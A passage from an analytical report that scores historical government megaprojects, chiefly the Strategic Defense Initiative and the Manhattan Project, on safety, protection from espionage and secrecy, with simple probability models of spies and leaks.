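In a March 1983 speech, Reagan imagined a country that could "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles before they reached our own soil". A White House statement published by the Reagan Library (2025) described SDI as a research program, but the speech had led the public to expect a shield over the whole country.

Officials soon scaled back their promises for SDI. According to a paper released by the Nautilus Institute (2012), the administration came to present it as a defense that would let some missiles through and would strengthen nuclear deterrence instead of replacing it. In 1987 the Pentagon endorsed a first phase meant to disrupt a Soviet first strike. GAO reported that the estimated cost of this phase fell from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989. Planners lowered the estimate by redesigning parts of the system,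 buying fewer of them and changing how they calculated costs.

In 1990 the program adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors and computer. After President Bush limited the mission to defending against small attacks in 1991, Congress barred space-based weapons from the first deployment. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin renamed the organization and gave priority to defense against shorter-range missiles that threatened troops and allies. He called this a shift away from "a crash program for deployment of space-based defenses". His wording gives some support for including SDI in the core list.

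Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, gave the program a test to pass. He set out his thinking in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* places within a plan for a gradual move from offensive to defensive weapons. Time reported his two criteria:

- **Survivability.** The defenses must withstand an attack on themselves. Otherwise an enemy would be tempted to destroy them first, and they could make war more likely.
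- **Cost-effectiveness at the margin.** Adding defenses must cost less than adding the weapons needed to overcome them.

The second criterion compares the cost of adding one more warhead with the cost of stopping it. Suppose the Soviet Union could add a warhead for $5 million and the United States had to spend $10 million to stop it. Every $1 billion of Soviet spending would add 200 warheads and force the United States to spend $2 billion. The United States would lose a spending race on those terms even if its defense worked perfectly. Cheap decoys make the criterion harder to meet, because the defender may have to shoot at them too.

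Congress wrote both criteria into law in 1985 and prohibited deployment unless the president certified that a system met them. No president had certified one by 1993.

### What $30 billion bought

The most ambitious designs used directed-energy weapons, lasers and particle beams that could hit a missile within minutes of launch. In 1987 an American Physical Society study group that had seen classified research found that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before it could be seriously considered for missile defense. The group thought it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to find out whether such weapons would be effective and could survive an attack.

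Later results support the physicists. SDI planned in 1984 to be ready by 1990 to demonstrate whole directed-energy systems. GAO found that by 1993 the program had met three of its four objectives for a space-based chemical laser, four of eight for a particle beam and one of five for a ground-based laser. Officials thought they needed four more years and $777 million to decide whether to demonstrate most of the systems. Lower funding explains part of the delay, since the program spent about $800 million less on directed energy over nine years than it had planned to spend in six.

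SDI spent $30.4 billion in total, including $7.9 billion on sensors, $7.4 billion on interceptors that destroy a target by hitting it, and $5.2 billion on directed energy. The program had not produced a working defense by the time Aspin renamed it. In 1993 the Pentagon expected to field an improved Patriot missile in 1998, a longer-range system for protecting troops in 2001, and, in 2004, a single site to defend the United States.

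GAO blamed some of the waste on optimistic budgets. Congress gave the program an average of 29 percent less than it requested, but program managers kept starting projects as if they would get the full amount. They canceled Starlab, an experiment in tracking targets and aiming weapons, after spending $600 million on it.

### Could anyone trust the software?

David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising SDI on the computers that would direct a battle. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

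His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. A slightly heavier load on a bridge causes slightly more strain, so engineers can test a few loads and infer what happens in between. But changing one digit in a program can completely alter its behavior. Testing every possible state is hopeless because the number of states grows too fast. A program with only 300 independent yes-or-no values has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

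Programmers therefore make software reliable mainly by using it, finding the faults and fixing them. Parnas described the military flying programmers out to ships by helicopter, and trucks in Vietnam with debugging notes on their walls. Programmers could not do this for SDI because nobody could stage a realistic attack by thousands of missiles, the enemy could change its warheads and decoys on the day of the attack, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he concluded that a country that could not trust its missile defense would have to keep its nuclear deterrent, so SDI could not achieve Reagan's aim.

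But the panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, judged in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that the software could be built with technology that could be developed in several years. The panel wanted a loosely coordinated system, in which groups of weapons would act largely on their own, so that engineers could test a small part and infer how the whole would perform. But its members agreed that managing the battle was the hardest problem in strategic defense, and warned that a system might never work at any price if the weapons were designed first and the software afterwards.

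How well tests of individual parts predict the performance of the whole system depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose three layers of defense each stop 80 percent of the warheads that reach them. If the layers fail independently, 0.8 percent of the warheads get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three layers relied on the same mistaken assumption about Soviet decoys, and that mistake cut each layer's success rate to 20 percent, 51 percent would get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Tests that used the same assumption would not reveal the problem.

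Other defenders questioned Parnas's standard. A July 1985 draft in the computer scientist John McCarthy's files, preserved by SAILDART (1985), argues that no law of computer science prevents a program from working reliably without a wartime test. That is true, but Parnas's main point was that nobody could know beforehand whether the program would work. A better reply, from a forum discussion archived by Yarchive, is that nobody has ever tested any system for fighting a nuclear war under nuclear attack, including the missiles that had supposedly kept the peace for 40 years.

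However, missiles can deter an enemy even if many of them would fail, since a few would do terrible damage, whereas a shield over cities fails if even a few warheads get through.

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with Parnas. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported the office's conclusion that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it faced a real attack. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, disputed this and maintained that a workable system was feasible.

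Parnas had the better argument about the shield Reagan described in 1983, but his case is weaker against the more modest versions. The Eastport Study Group expected early defenses only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and software with serious faults might do that. The testing problem also applies to safety. No one could have been sure in advance that a system that had to fire within minutes, with little human involvement, wouldn't fire at a harmless rocket.

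### The 1984 test and SDI's secrets

The Army began the Homing Overlay Experiment in 1977 to test whether an interceptor could destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. The first three attempts missed. The fourth succeeded on 10 June 1984, and the result was used early on to promote SDI. In 1993 former officials told the New York Times that the program had rigged the test to deceive the Soviet Union and had also misled Congress. Aspin ordered an inquiry, and Senator David Pryor asked GAO for another.

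GAO reported in July 1994 that a deception plan had existed but had not affected the successful test. For the first two attempts, the Army put explosives on the target so that a near miss would look like a hit. The interceptor missed by too much for the trick to work, according to Stars and Stripes' *Star Wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive Soviets* (1994), and the Defense Department dropped the plan before the third attempt. GAO found that the fourth interceptor hit the target, guided by its own infrared sensor. The target carried a radio beacon, but The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army account, quotes investigators who found that the interceptor had no receiver for it.

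The Defense Department never told Congress about the deception plan. It also didn't disclose that it had made the fourth target easier for an infrared sensor to find. GAO considered that step reasonable for an early experiment, but Pryor still believed it was part of a pattern of deception. He had some reason for suspicion, because Aviation Week (1992) had reported a GAO finding that senior SDI officials exaggerated the results of four of seven key flight tests, although the officials disputed most of the charges.

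Officials also chose when to reveal a test. In September 1986 the United States deliberately crashed two of its satellites into each other in orbit. According to *Smashing satellites as part of the Delta 180 Strategic Defense Initiative mission* in The Space Review, the mission stayed classified until it had succeeded. If a program announces its successes and can keep its failures secret, outsiders will overestimate its progress.

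Some information about SDI did become public. In letters made public in 1987, Roy Woodruff, who had run weapons work at the Livermore laboratory, complained that Edward Teller had given officials an overly optimistic account of a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* also accuses the Office of Technology Assessment's staff of releasing highly classified information about SDI, but this is weak evidence on its own because it comes from a supporter of the program attacking one of its main critics.

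Soviet intelligence wanted SDI's secrets. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, noticed an intruder searching military computers for terms such as "SDI". Stoll invented files about a fake SDI network to keep him connected long enough to trace. The intruder belonged to a group of West Germans who sold what they found to the KGB. A German court convicted three of them in 1990, but there was no proof that they had obtained anything important. In 1996 American agents arrested a former KGB officer, Vladimir Galkin, and accused him of seeking SDI secrets, but prosecutors soon dropped the case.

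### How much a clean record is worth

A canceled program has few accidents partly because it built little. If serious accidents happen at an average rate of *λ* per plant per year, the chance of seeing none in *t* plant-years is e^(−*λt*). Cool Water had run for about two years when the Corporation closed. If such plants averaged one serious accident every 20 plant-years, Cool Water would have had a 90 percent chance of having none in that time. Ten plants running for 20 years would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having none.

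A plant ten times as safe would have had a 99 percent chance of two clean years. Cool Water's record is only 1.1 times as likely for the safe plant as for the dangerous one, so it barely helps to tell them apart. SDI's record is even less informative, because nobody built the finished system, with thousands of armed satellites, that would have posed the main dangers.

The way a forecaster counts the two programs makes a large difference to the base rate. Of the six programs scored so far whose safety faced a real test, none fully met the goal, four partly met it and two did not. Adding synthetic fuels and SDI gives these rates:

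| Treatment of the two programs | Strict success rate | Lenient success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out as missing | 0 of 6 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Counted as safe | 2 of 8 (25%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Counted as failed | 0 of 8 (0%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

It is best to leave the two programs out of the count. Counting them as safe would make them the only complete successes on the list, only because they built so little, while counting them as failures would confuse missing a technical goal with hurting people. Leaving them out may make the success rate look slightly too high, since environmental problems helped end the synthetic fuels program. Excluding SDI is less of a concern because that program lost its purpose when the Soviet Union broke up.

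Cancellation matters much less for scoring security and secrecy, because a spy can steal the design of an unfinished weapon and a newspaper can reveal a failed test. SDI had to protect its secrets from a capable rival for ten years, so it can be scored on both goals even though its safety was never tested. Reagan offered to share finished defenses with the Soviet Union, but the government still classified much of the research, so the program had a security goal. The "met" below is the least certain of the six scores. It is based on the absence of any proven major theft, and new evidence from Russian archives could overturn it.

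| Program | Goal | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fuels | Safety | Never tested | Congress set environmental conditions, but the program ended with only a few plants running. |
| Synthetic fuels | Security | Not set | The government wanted industry to adopt the technology, and "energy security" meant less imported oil. |
| Synthetic fuels | Secrecy | Not set | The program was public, and its law provided for access to information. |
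| SDI | Safety | Never tested | It fielded no defenses, so nobody learned whether a finished system would avoid accidents. |
| SDI | Security | Met | Soviet intelligence sought its secrets, but there is no public proof of a major theft. |
| SDI | Secrecy | Partly met | It hid a deception plan for about a decade and kept a major test secret until it succeeded, but disputes over its progress leaked. |

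## How well programs kept their technology from rivals

SDI's security record looks clean today, as the Manhattan Project's did to its own officials in 1944. They wrote in an internal history that their agents had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". But by 1944 the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been giving atomic secrets to Moscow for more than two years. The officials' statement became public 70 years later, when *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reported that the Energy Department had declassified the missing page.

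### The spies and what they took

Moscow learned in September 1941 that British and American officials were discussing an atomic bomb, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a US Energy Department history, names John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official, as the likely source. Moscow also obtained the Maud Report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway, quoted in The New York Review of Books, says Cairncross was "almost certainly" the source of that too.

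The most valuable material came later, from people who worked on the bomb. Five of them are the best known today:

| Spy and job | What he could see | What he passed on | Officials knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, theoretical physicist at Los Alamos | Bomb design across the laboratory, and a uranium plant at Oak Ridge | Detailed bomb design and methods of separating uranium | 1949 | 1950 |
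| Theodore Hall, junior physicist at Los Alamos | Work on the plutonium bomb | Bomb design and methods of separating uranium | Early 1950s | 1995 |
| David Greenglass, Army machinist at Los Alamos | Shapes and casting of the explosive charges | Information on the bomb and part of its trigger | 1950 | 1950 |
| George Koval, Army radiation-safety specialist at Oak Ridge and Dayton | Plants that made uranium and polonium | Details of the plants and how to make polonium | 1954 | 2007 |
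| Oscar Seborer, Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | The circuit that fired the bomb's detonators | Unknown | 1955 | 2019 |

The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr judges that Fuchs did the most damage. Fuchs belonged to the scientific staff and could attend technical meetings across the laboratory (Carr 2020, *Oscar Seborer*). He had also helped design the controls of a uranium enrichment plant, so he understood both how to make the material and how to use it. Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet bomb scientists, wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

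George Koval was a trained Soviet military intelligence officer born in Iowa. The US Army drafted him, sent him to college and posted him to Oak Ridge in August 1944 with top-secret clearance. In June 1945 it moved him to Dayton, Ohio, where the Manhattan Project made polonium for the initiator, the bomb part that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. His description of the manufacturing process reached Moscow in February 1946, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The Soviet Union could hardly have arranged these postings, which the nuclear historian Robert Norris calls "just a lucky hit", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*.

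The value of Seborer's spying is disputed. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him from FBI files. The lawyer who had passed on his material told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But KGB headquarters wrote in 1947 that it had hardly used his group. The New York Times suggested that Seborer probably knew more than the other Los Alamos spies. Carr rejects this because Seborer's jobs gave him close knowledge of only a few electronic parts. Carr rates his information about as useful as Greenglass's. Carr has the better case, although Seborer may have read material that his jobs did not require.

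Other spies included Russell McNutt, who supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the project's Canadian branch, who handed over 162 micrograms of enriched uranium. Guive Assadi's *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites an estimate that Moscow received about 10,000 pages of technical material. In a 2010 talk for the Carnegie Council, Michael Gordin, a historian of Soviet science, put the number of "very pertinent" pages at about 1,000. Either amount could include engineering detail as well as basic ideas.

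### One design from two sources

The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The Soviet Union had trouble getting enough uranium for this because Groves had secured 97 percent of the world's known supply. The Soviets' poor ore was good enough to make plutonium in a reactor, but reactor-made plutonium gives off stray neutrons. In this simple design, the neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos solved the problem with implosion, in which explosives around a plutonium core squeeze it until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

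Fuchs and Hall both told Moscow about implosion, neither knowing that the other was a spy. The second source was valuable because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, suspected the Americans of feeding him false information. The project's leaders also had reason to fear execution if the first test failed.

Historians disagree about how much of the design the two men supplied. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that they conveyed the basic idea without scales or formulas and left the Soviet scientists to work out the rest. OSTI describes Fuchs's information as detailed and calls the first Soviet bomb "virtually identical in design" to the one tested at Trinity. Such a close match would be surprising if Moscow had received only the basic idea.

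### Why counterintelligence failed

The Manhattan Project's elaborate security system included eleven branch offices, bodyguards who also kept watch on leading scientists, and undercover agents who posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The agents investigated every unexplained breakdown and confirmed no enemy sabotage. Disgruntled workers probably drove the nails found in vital power cables at Oak Ridge. In March 1945 a Japanese balloon bomb hit a power line and briefly shut down the Hanford reactors, apparently by chance.

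The system also caught some Soviet spies. In early 1943 investigators found that employees of the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate through local communists. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless jobs where it could watch them. In 1944 the FBI uncovered a similar operation in Chicago. One scientist dismissed there was a reserve officer whom the Army posted to northern Canada, and security officers had to retrieve classified papers from his baggage.

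The FBI and Army intelligence may have missed the Los Alamos spies partly because they divided responsibility for catching them and, according to Assadi, were hostile to each other. This can be only part of the explanation, because the same agencies broke up the groups at Berkeley and Chicago.

The project's need for talent probably mattered more. Groves believed that "speed of accomplishment was paramount", so he weighed a scientist's usefulness against the risk. The best-known case is Robert Oppenheimer, who had given money to communist causes and whose wife and brother had been Communist Party members. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have links to the party. Groves ordered his clearance the next month, and later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have given it. A stricter rule would have removed the project's laboratory director,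 and there is no good evidence that he spied. A stricter American rule might also have missed Fuchs, because the Americans relied on Britain to vet the scientists it sent.

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues that the Manhattan Project's security system worked against the Axis powers and largely hid the project from Congress and the public, but failed against Soviet spies. Groves feared that Congress would cut off the money or investigate him after the war. He later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty.

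Compartmentalization, giving people only the information they needed for their work, was the main defense against disloyal insiders. It limited what Greenglass and Seborer could easily learn, but Fuchs needed broad access to do his job. It also slowed research. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that without it the project could have had its enriched uranium 18 months earlier. Szilard intensely disliked the policy, and nobody can test his figure, but even moderate critics such as Arthur Compton wanted more exchange between the laboratories.

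The same security system kept Germany and Japan out of the Manhattan Project because those countries had few sympathizers inside it. Many of the project's scientists had fled fascism. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had many admirers among educated Americans and Britons, and most of its atomic spies volunteered. OSTI reports that the United States quickly caught most German spies and that none got into the project. Security officers found no Axis attempt to spy on the project, so their success against Germany and Japan is weak evidence of how they would have handled a determined effort.

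Groves made a mistake because he did not know how much Moscow had learned. When the Soviet Union asked for 16 tons of uranium compounds under the wartime aid program, he worried that refusing would reveal American interest in uranium, so he sent 1,000 pounds of uranium salts and two pounds of metal. According to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), the shipment helped Soviet experiments and did not hide American interest in uranium, since Stalin already knew about the bomb project.

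### How a loyal workforce can fail

Fewer than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees were Soviet spies, Assadi calculates. A workforce can therefore be more than 99.9 percent loyal and still lose its most important secrets. The arithmetic is the same as for leaks. If each of *N* people has an independent probability *q* of spying, the chance that none of them spies is:

*P*(no spy) = (1 − *q*)^*N*

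If a laboratory has 2,000 people, roughly the size of the wartime staff at Los Alamos, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, the chance that none of them is a spy is 0.999^2,000, or about 14 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the laboratory would have to cut the risk to about 1 in 19,000 per person, which is too small for any interview or background check to measure.

Suppose vetting removes nine out of ten spies, cutting each person's risk of being a spy to 1 in 10,000. The laboratory then has an 82 percent chance of having no spy. But for the whole Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak, the chance is about 4 in a million. The practical answer is to let fewer people see anything worth stealing, which reduces *N*. A project can restrict access to a bomb's dimensions more easily than to a physicist's general understanding.

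The formula assumes that people decide independently, but spies often share motives and contacts. Greenglass worked through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and Fuchs's sister helped him meet his courier. Shared motives make it more likely that a program has either no spies or many. Suppose a rival's ideology is equally likely to be popular or unpopular. If it is popular, each person has a 1 in 500 chance of spying, and if it is unpopular, nobody spies. The average risk is still 1 in 1,000, but the laboratory's chance of having no spy rises from 14 percent to 51 percent. A program with no spies may therefore have been lucky that its rival's ideology was unpopular.

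### What the theft was worth

Holloway, quoted by Assadi, estimates that without any intelligence from the West the Soviet Union could have built its first bomb by 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949, so spying saved it roughly two to three years. OSTI puts the gain at 12 to 18 months or more. Both figures are informed guesses about how long the Soviet program would have taken without spying.

Gordin accepts that the stolen data saved the project "much uncertainty" but doubts that it saved any time. Soviet scientists could not trust the data, so Beria set up parallel laboratories to check it repeatedly. Beria allowed only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies to see it, and they had to sign for it. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, passed hints to his colleagues by suggesting promising lines of research as if they were his own, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York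 (1995). Many Soviet physicists learned only in the late 1980s how much of their work had depended on spies.

Assadi replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, but a project finishes only when its slowest part is ready. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the Soviet project's bottleneck was uranium. If the scientists would have had to wait for uranium anyway, learning the design sooner would have saved them little time.

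Implosion is the best reason to think the theft saved time. Los Alamos discovered in 1944 that reactor-made plutonium would not work in the simple design, and needed about a year to make implosion work. The Mayak reactor started only in 1948, so without a warning, Soviet scientists might not have found the problem until they tested its plutonium that year or later. They might then have spent a year or more on a new design while the plutonium sat unused. This supports a gain at the lower end of the estimates, although Soviet physicists were good enough that they might have foreseen the problem.

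Soviet leaders could have gained more from the stolen information if they had used it sooner. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, they knew a good deal about the American bomb project during the war but felt no urgency, even when the United States was about to test a bomb.

Even if the Soviet Union got the bomb only a year or two sooner, the effects may have been large. Stalin at first refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, then agreed in 1950. Assadi argues that he changed his mind partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the United States from intervening. But American troops had left South Korea in 1949, which gave Stalin another reason, and Gordin cautions that the link remains unclear without the North Korean archives.

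### The Smyth Report

The United States also deliberately published a great deal about the bomb. Less than a week after Hiroshima, the government released an official account of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Officials thought citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon. They also hoped a clear line between open and secret information would discourage former employees and journalists from revealing more. Groves considered a fact safe to publish if a well-equipped laboratory could work it out for itself within one or two years.

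The Soviet government translated the Smyth Report and gave it to thousands of engineers and workers. The report showed them which methods of separating uranium might work, what problems they would meet and how large an industry they would need. Its omissions also gave hints. Gordin thinks most of what the Soviet project needed was public. But the report left out implosion, and Fuchs and Hall supplied that information.

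Historians cannot say how much time the Smyth Report saved the Soviet project, because much about that project remains secret. In the symposium by Schweber and colleagues, the historian Barton Bernstein calls the report's effect "rather unclear". The report does not count against the Manhattan Project's security score, because the US government published it itself. But it makes the spies' contribution harder to measure, because Soviet scientists used the report and the spies' information together.

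### The British and Soviet programs

Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and joined the atomic research center at Harwell. He kept passing secrets to Moscow until the summer of 1948 or early 1949, during the British bomb program's own crash years. American and British codebreakers exposed him in 1949 by matching details in decrypted Soviet cables to his career. He confessed in January 1950, after his interrogator led him to believe he might keep his job. Bruno Pontecorvo, who had spied on the wartime project in Canada, moved to British atomic research in 1949 and defected to the Soviet Union the next year. By then Moscow already had the most valuable American designs, so the British secrets probably helped it less.

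The Soviet program was far harder to infiltrate. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to return by parachute, but the authorities immediately caught almost all of them and shot them. American analysts had to rely on newspapers, defectors and reports from occupied Germany. In September 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953, almost four years later than it did.

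Poor organization weakened the American effort to gather intelligence on the Soviet bomb program. In a book reviewed by Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, Vince Houghton argues that the United States learned much more about Germany's program than about the Soviet one because Groves ran the German intelligence effort centrally. Central control may explain some of the difference, but better organization could not have made up for having no sources inside the Soviet Union.

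We rate this goal as "met" for the Soviet bomb program, with the reservation that its defenses faced an easier test than the Manhattan Project's. The United States already had the bomb, so it had little reason to steal the Soviet design and instead wanted to know when the Soviet bomb would be ready.

### Hackers and vaccines

By 2020 a foreign government could try to steal a program's technology without recruiting anyone inside it. In July of that year British, American and Canadian security agencies accused a group of Russian state hackers of attacking organizations developing Covid-19 vaccines. The same month the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men, accusing them of working partly for China's Ministry of State Security and of probing the networks of companies working on vaccines and treatments. In November Microsoft reported that one Russian and two North Korean groups had attacked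 seven companies and research organizations in the field. It had blocked most of the attacks but indicated that some had succeeded.

The clearest known loss happened outside Operation Warp Speed. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which was reviewing the Pfizer vaccine for the European Union, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. The hackers took documents about the vaccine, and altered versions of some later appeared online. Pfizer could not have prevented this by protecting its own laboratories, because regulators, contractors and trial sites also needed its data. *N* in the formula for spies therefore includes every organization that holds a copy.

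There is little sign that rivals gained much from the hacking. The developers of Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, approved in August 2020, used a method they had already tried against Ebola. China relied on older vaccine technology and did not approve a domestically developed mRNA vaccine, the type made by Pfizer and Moderna, until March 2023. A factory cannot learn to produce hundreds of millions of doses from a set of stolen documents. No known attack seriously delayed Warp Speed's vaccines either, though the public record may be incomplete because companies and governments often do not disclose break-ins.

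Apollo and the swine flu program both score "not set" because neither had a comparable security goal. NASA and its contractors protected some technical details, but the government wanted the world to watch the Moon landing and did not design the program around keeping its technology from rivals. The swine flu program made its vaccine with well-known methods and faced no rival.

"Not met" is the fairest score for the Manhattan Project because it tried to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union as well as from its wartime enemies, and the Soviet Union is the only rival known to have seriously tried to steal it. The score would be "met" if only the wartime enemies counted, and might be "partly met" if every rival counted equally.

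| Program | Security score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Not met | It kept out Germany and Japan, but Soviet spies took the design of the plutonium bomb and thousands of pages of technical material. |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Met | No Western agent is known to have got inside, although the United States had little reason to steal the design. |
| British atomic bomb | Not met | Fuchs passed secrets to Moscow from the program's own research center. |
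| Operation Warp Speed | Partly met | State hackers attacked vaccine developers and some attacks succeeded, but there is no proof that a rival copied a vaccine or seriously delayed one. |

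## How well programs stayed hidden

A secret program may have to hide from several groups. Enemies might bomb it or try to overtake it, and allies might demand a share of the results. Legislators might cut off its funding, and members of the public might object or pass on what they know. The Manhattan Project tried to hide from all four groups.

| Audience | What it knew before Hiroshima | Secrecy goal |
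|---|---|---|
| Enemies | Germany and Japan apparently never learned that the United States was close to a bomb. | Met |
| Allies | Britain was a partner, but the Soviet Union knew about the project from its spies. | Not met |
| Congress | Officials briefed seven members in 1944, and most of the others knew nothing. | Met |
| Public | Newspapers printed a few hints, but none explained the project. | Met |

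The project withheld information even from Britain. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, British officials found that the Americans were using compartmentalization as an excuse to do so, and the two governments took months to settle the dispute.

### Hiding the bomb from Congress and the press

At first the Army paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved for the Army's engineers. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, which was too much to take from those funds. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush therefore briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February and four senators in June. These seven members, out of 531 in Congress, promised to get the money approved without public discussion of its purpose.

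Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, reports that $800 million for the project was hidden in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found no real debate about what the bill contained.

A few legislators were harder to satisfy. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who paid his own way to inspect military sites for waste, became suspicious when the Army would not let him visit Oak Ridge. In February 1945 he demanded an explanation before he would approve more money, and Stimson had to talk him out of objecting on the House floor. Patterson (1945), a War Department memo, warns of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the project's size and cost. Engel and four colleagues toured Oak Ridge that May. The arrangement was under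 strain after little more than a year, so it might not have survived a much longer war.

Keeping the project secret from Congress served the sponsors' goal, but it also meant that hardly anyone outside the executive branch could question its cost or the risks it posed to people living nearby.

Most workers did not know what their own plant produced, so they had little to reveal. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, managers split up blueprints, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At the plant that enriched uranium with electromagnets, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of what it produced.

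The press was harder to control because wartime censorship was voluntary. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of substances that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had feared that such a request would do more harm than good, presumably because editors could infer from the forbidden topics what the government was hiding. The list also included elements such as ytterbium that had little to do with the bomb, which made its purpose harder to guess.

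Censors checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, but they let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news because complete silence about such large building sites would have looked odd. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship* reports that the officer in charge at Hanford promised local editors the full story as soon as it broke if they kept quiet until then.

Some stories about the Manhattan Project reached the press. Late in 1943, several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft service mentioning secret work at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) ranks as the worst a March 1944 article by John Raper, a Cleveland Press columnist who had been on vacation in New Mexico. Raper named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer and reported rumors of tremendous explosions. He thought the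 most interesting theory was that Oppenheimer was building a beam to stop the engines of German planes.

Groves blocked any follow-up stories and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. No enemy seems to have acted on the article. Wellerstein concludes that the project was lucky, because an alert enemy could have pieced together clues that were already public.

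Smaller lapses were common in the Manhattan Project. Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes the declassified Manhattan District History, which records more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In one unusual case, Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

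### What Parliament knew about the British bomb

Britain's ministers decided to develop atomic weapons in January 1947, under what the History of Government blog calls "conditions of special secrecy". The public heard nothing until 12 May 1948, when the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, told the House of Commons that Britain was developing "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons". When a member asked for more detail, Alexander said that giving it would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1948).

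Members of Parliament kept asking for information. In December 1949, when asked how withholding it served the public, the supply minister, George Strauss, said only that the government always kept defense projects secret (Hansard, 1949). The government announced in February 1952 that it would test a weapon in Australia that year, but Parliament learned the cost only after the test. One member then pointed out that the current estimates for the Ministry of Supply contained a sum of exactly £100 million, which anyone could have looked up (Hansard, 1952).

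In May 1948 the British government admitted that it was working on a bomb but kept the details secret, which is easier than hiding a whole program. It kept those details from Parliament and the public, but not from the Soviet Union, which had a spy in the program, the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

### How long can many people keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a model of how long a shared secret lasts. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. As with spies, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year, if they act independently, is:

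*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes treats *φ* as a constant rate of exposure. The chance that the secret is out after *t* years is then:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*φt*)

To estimate *p*, he took three secrets that came out and assumed each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting *L* to one half gives *φ* = ln 2/*t*, and therefore *p* = 1 − (1 − ln 2/*t*)^(1/*N*).

| Secret | People (*N*) | Years (*t*) | Yearly chance per person (*p*) |
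|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

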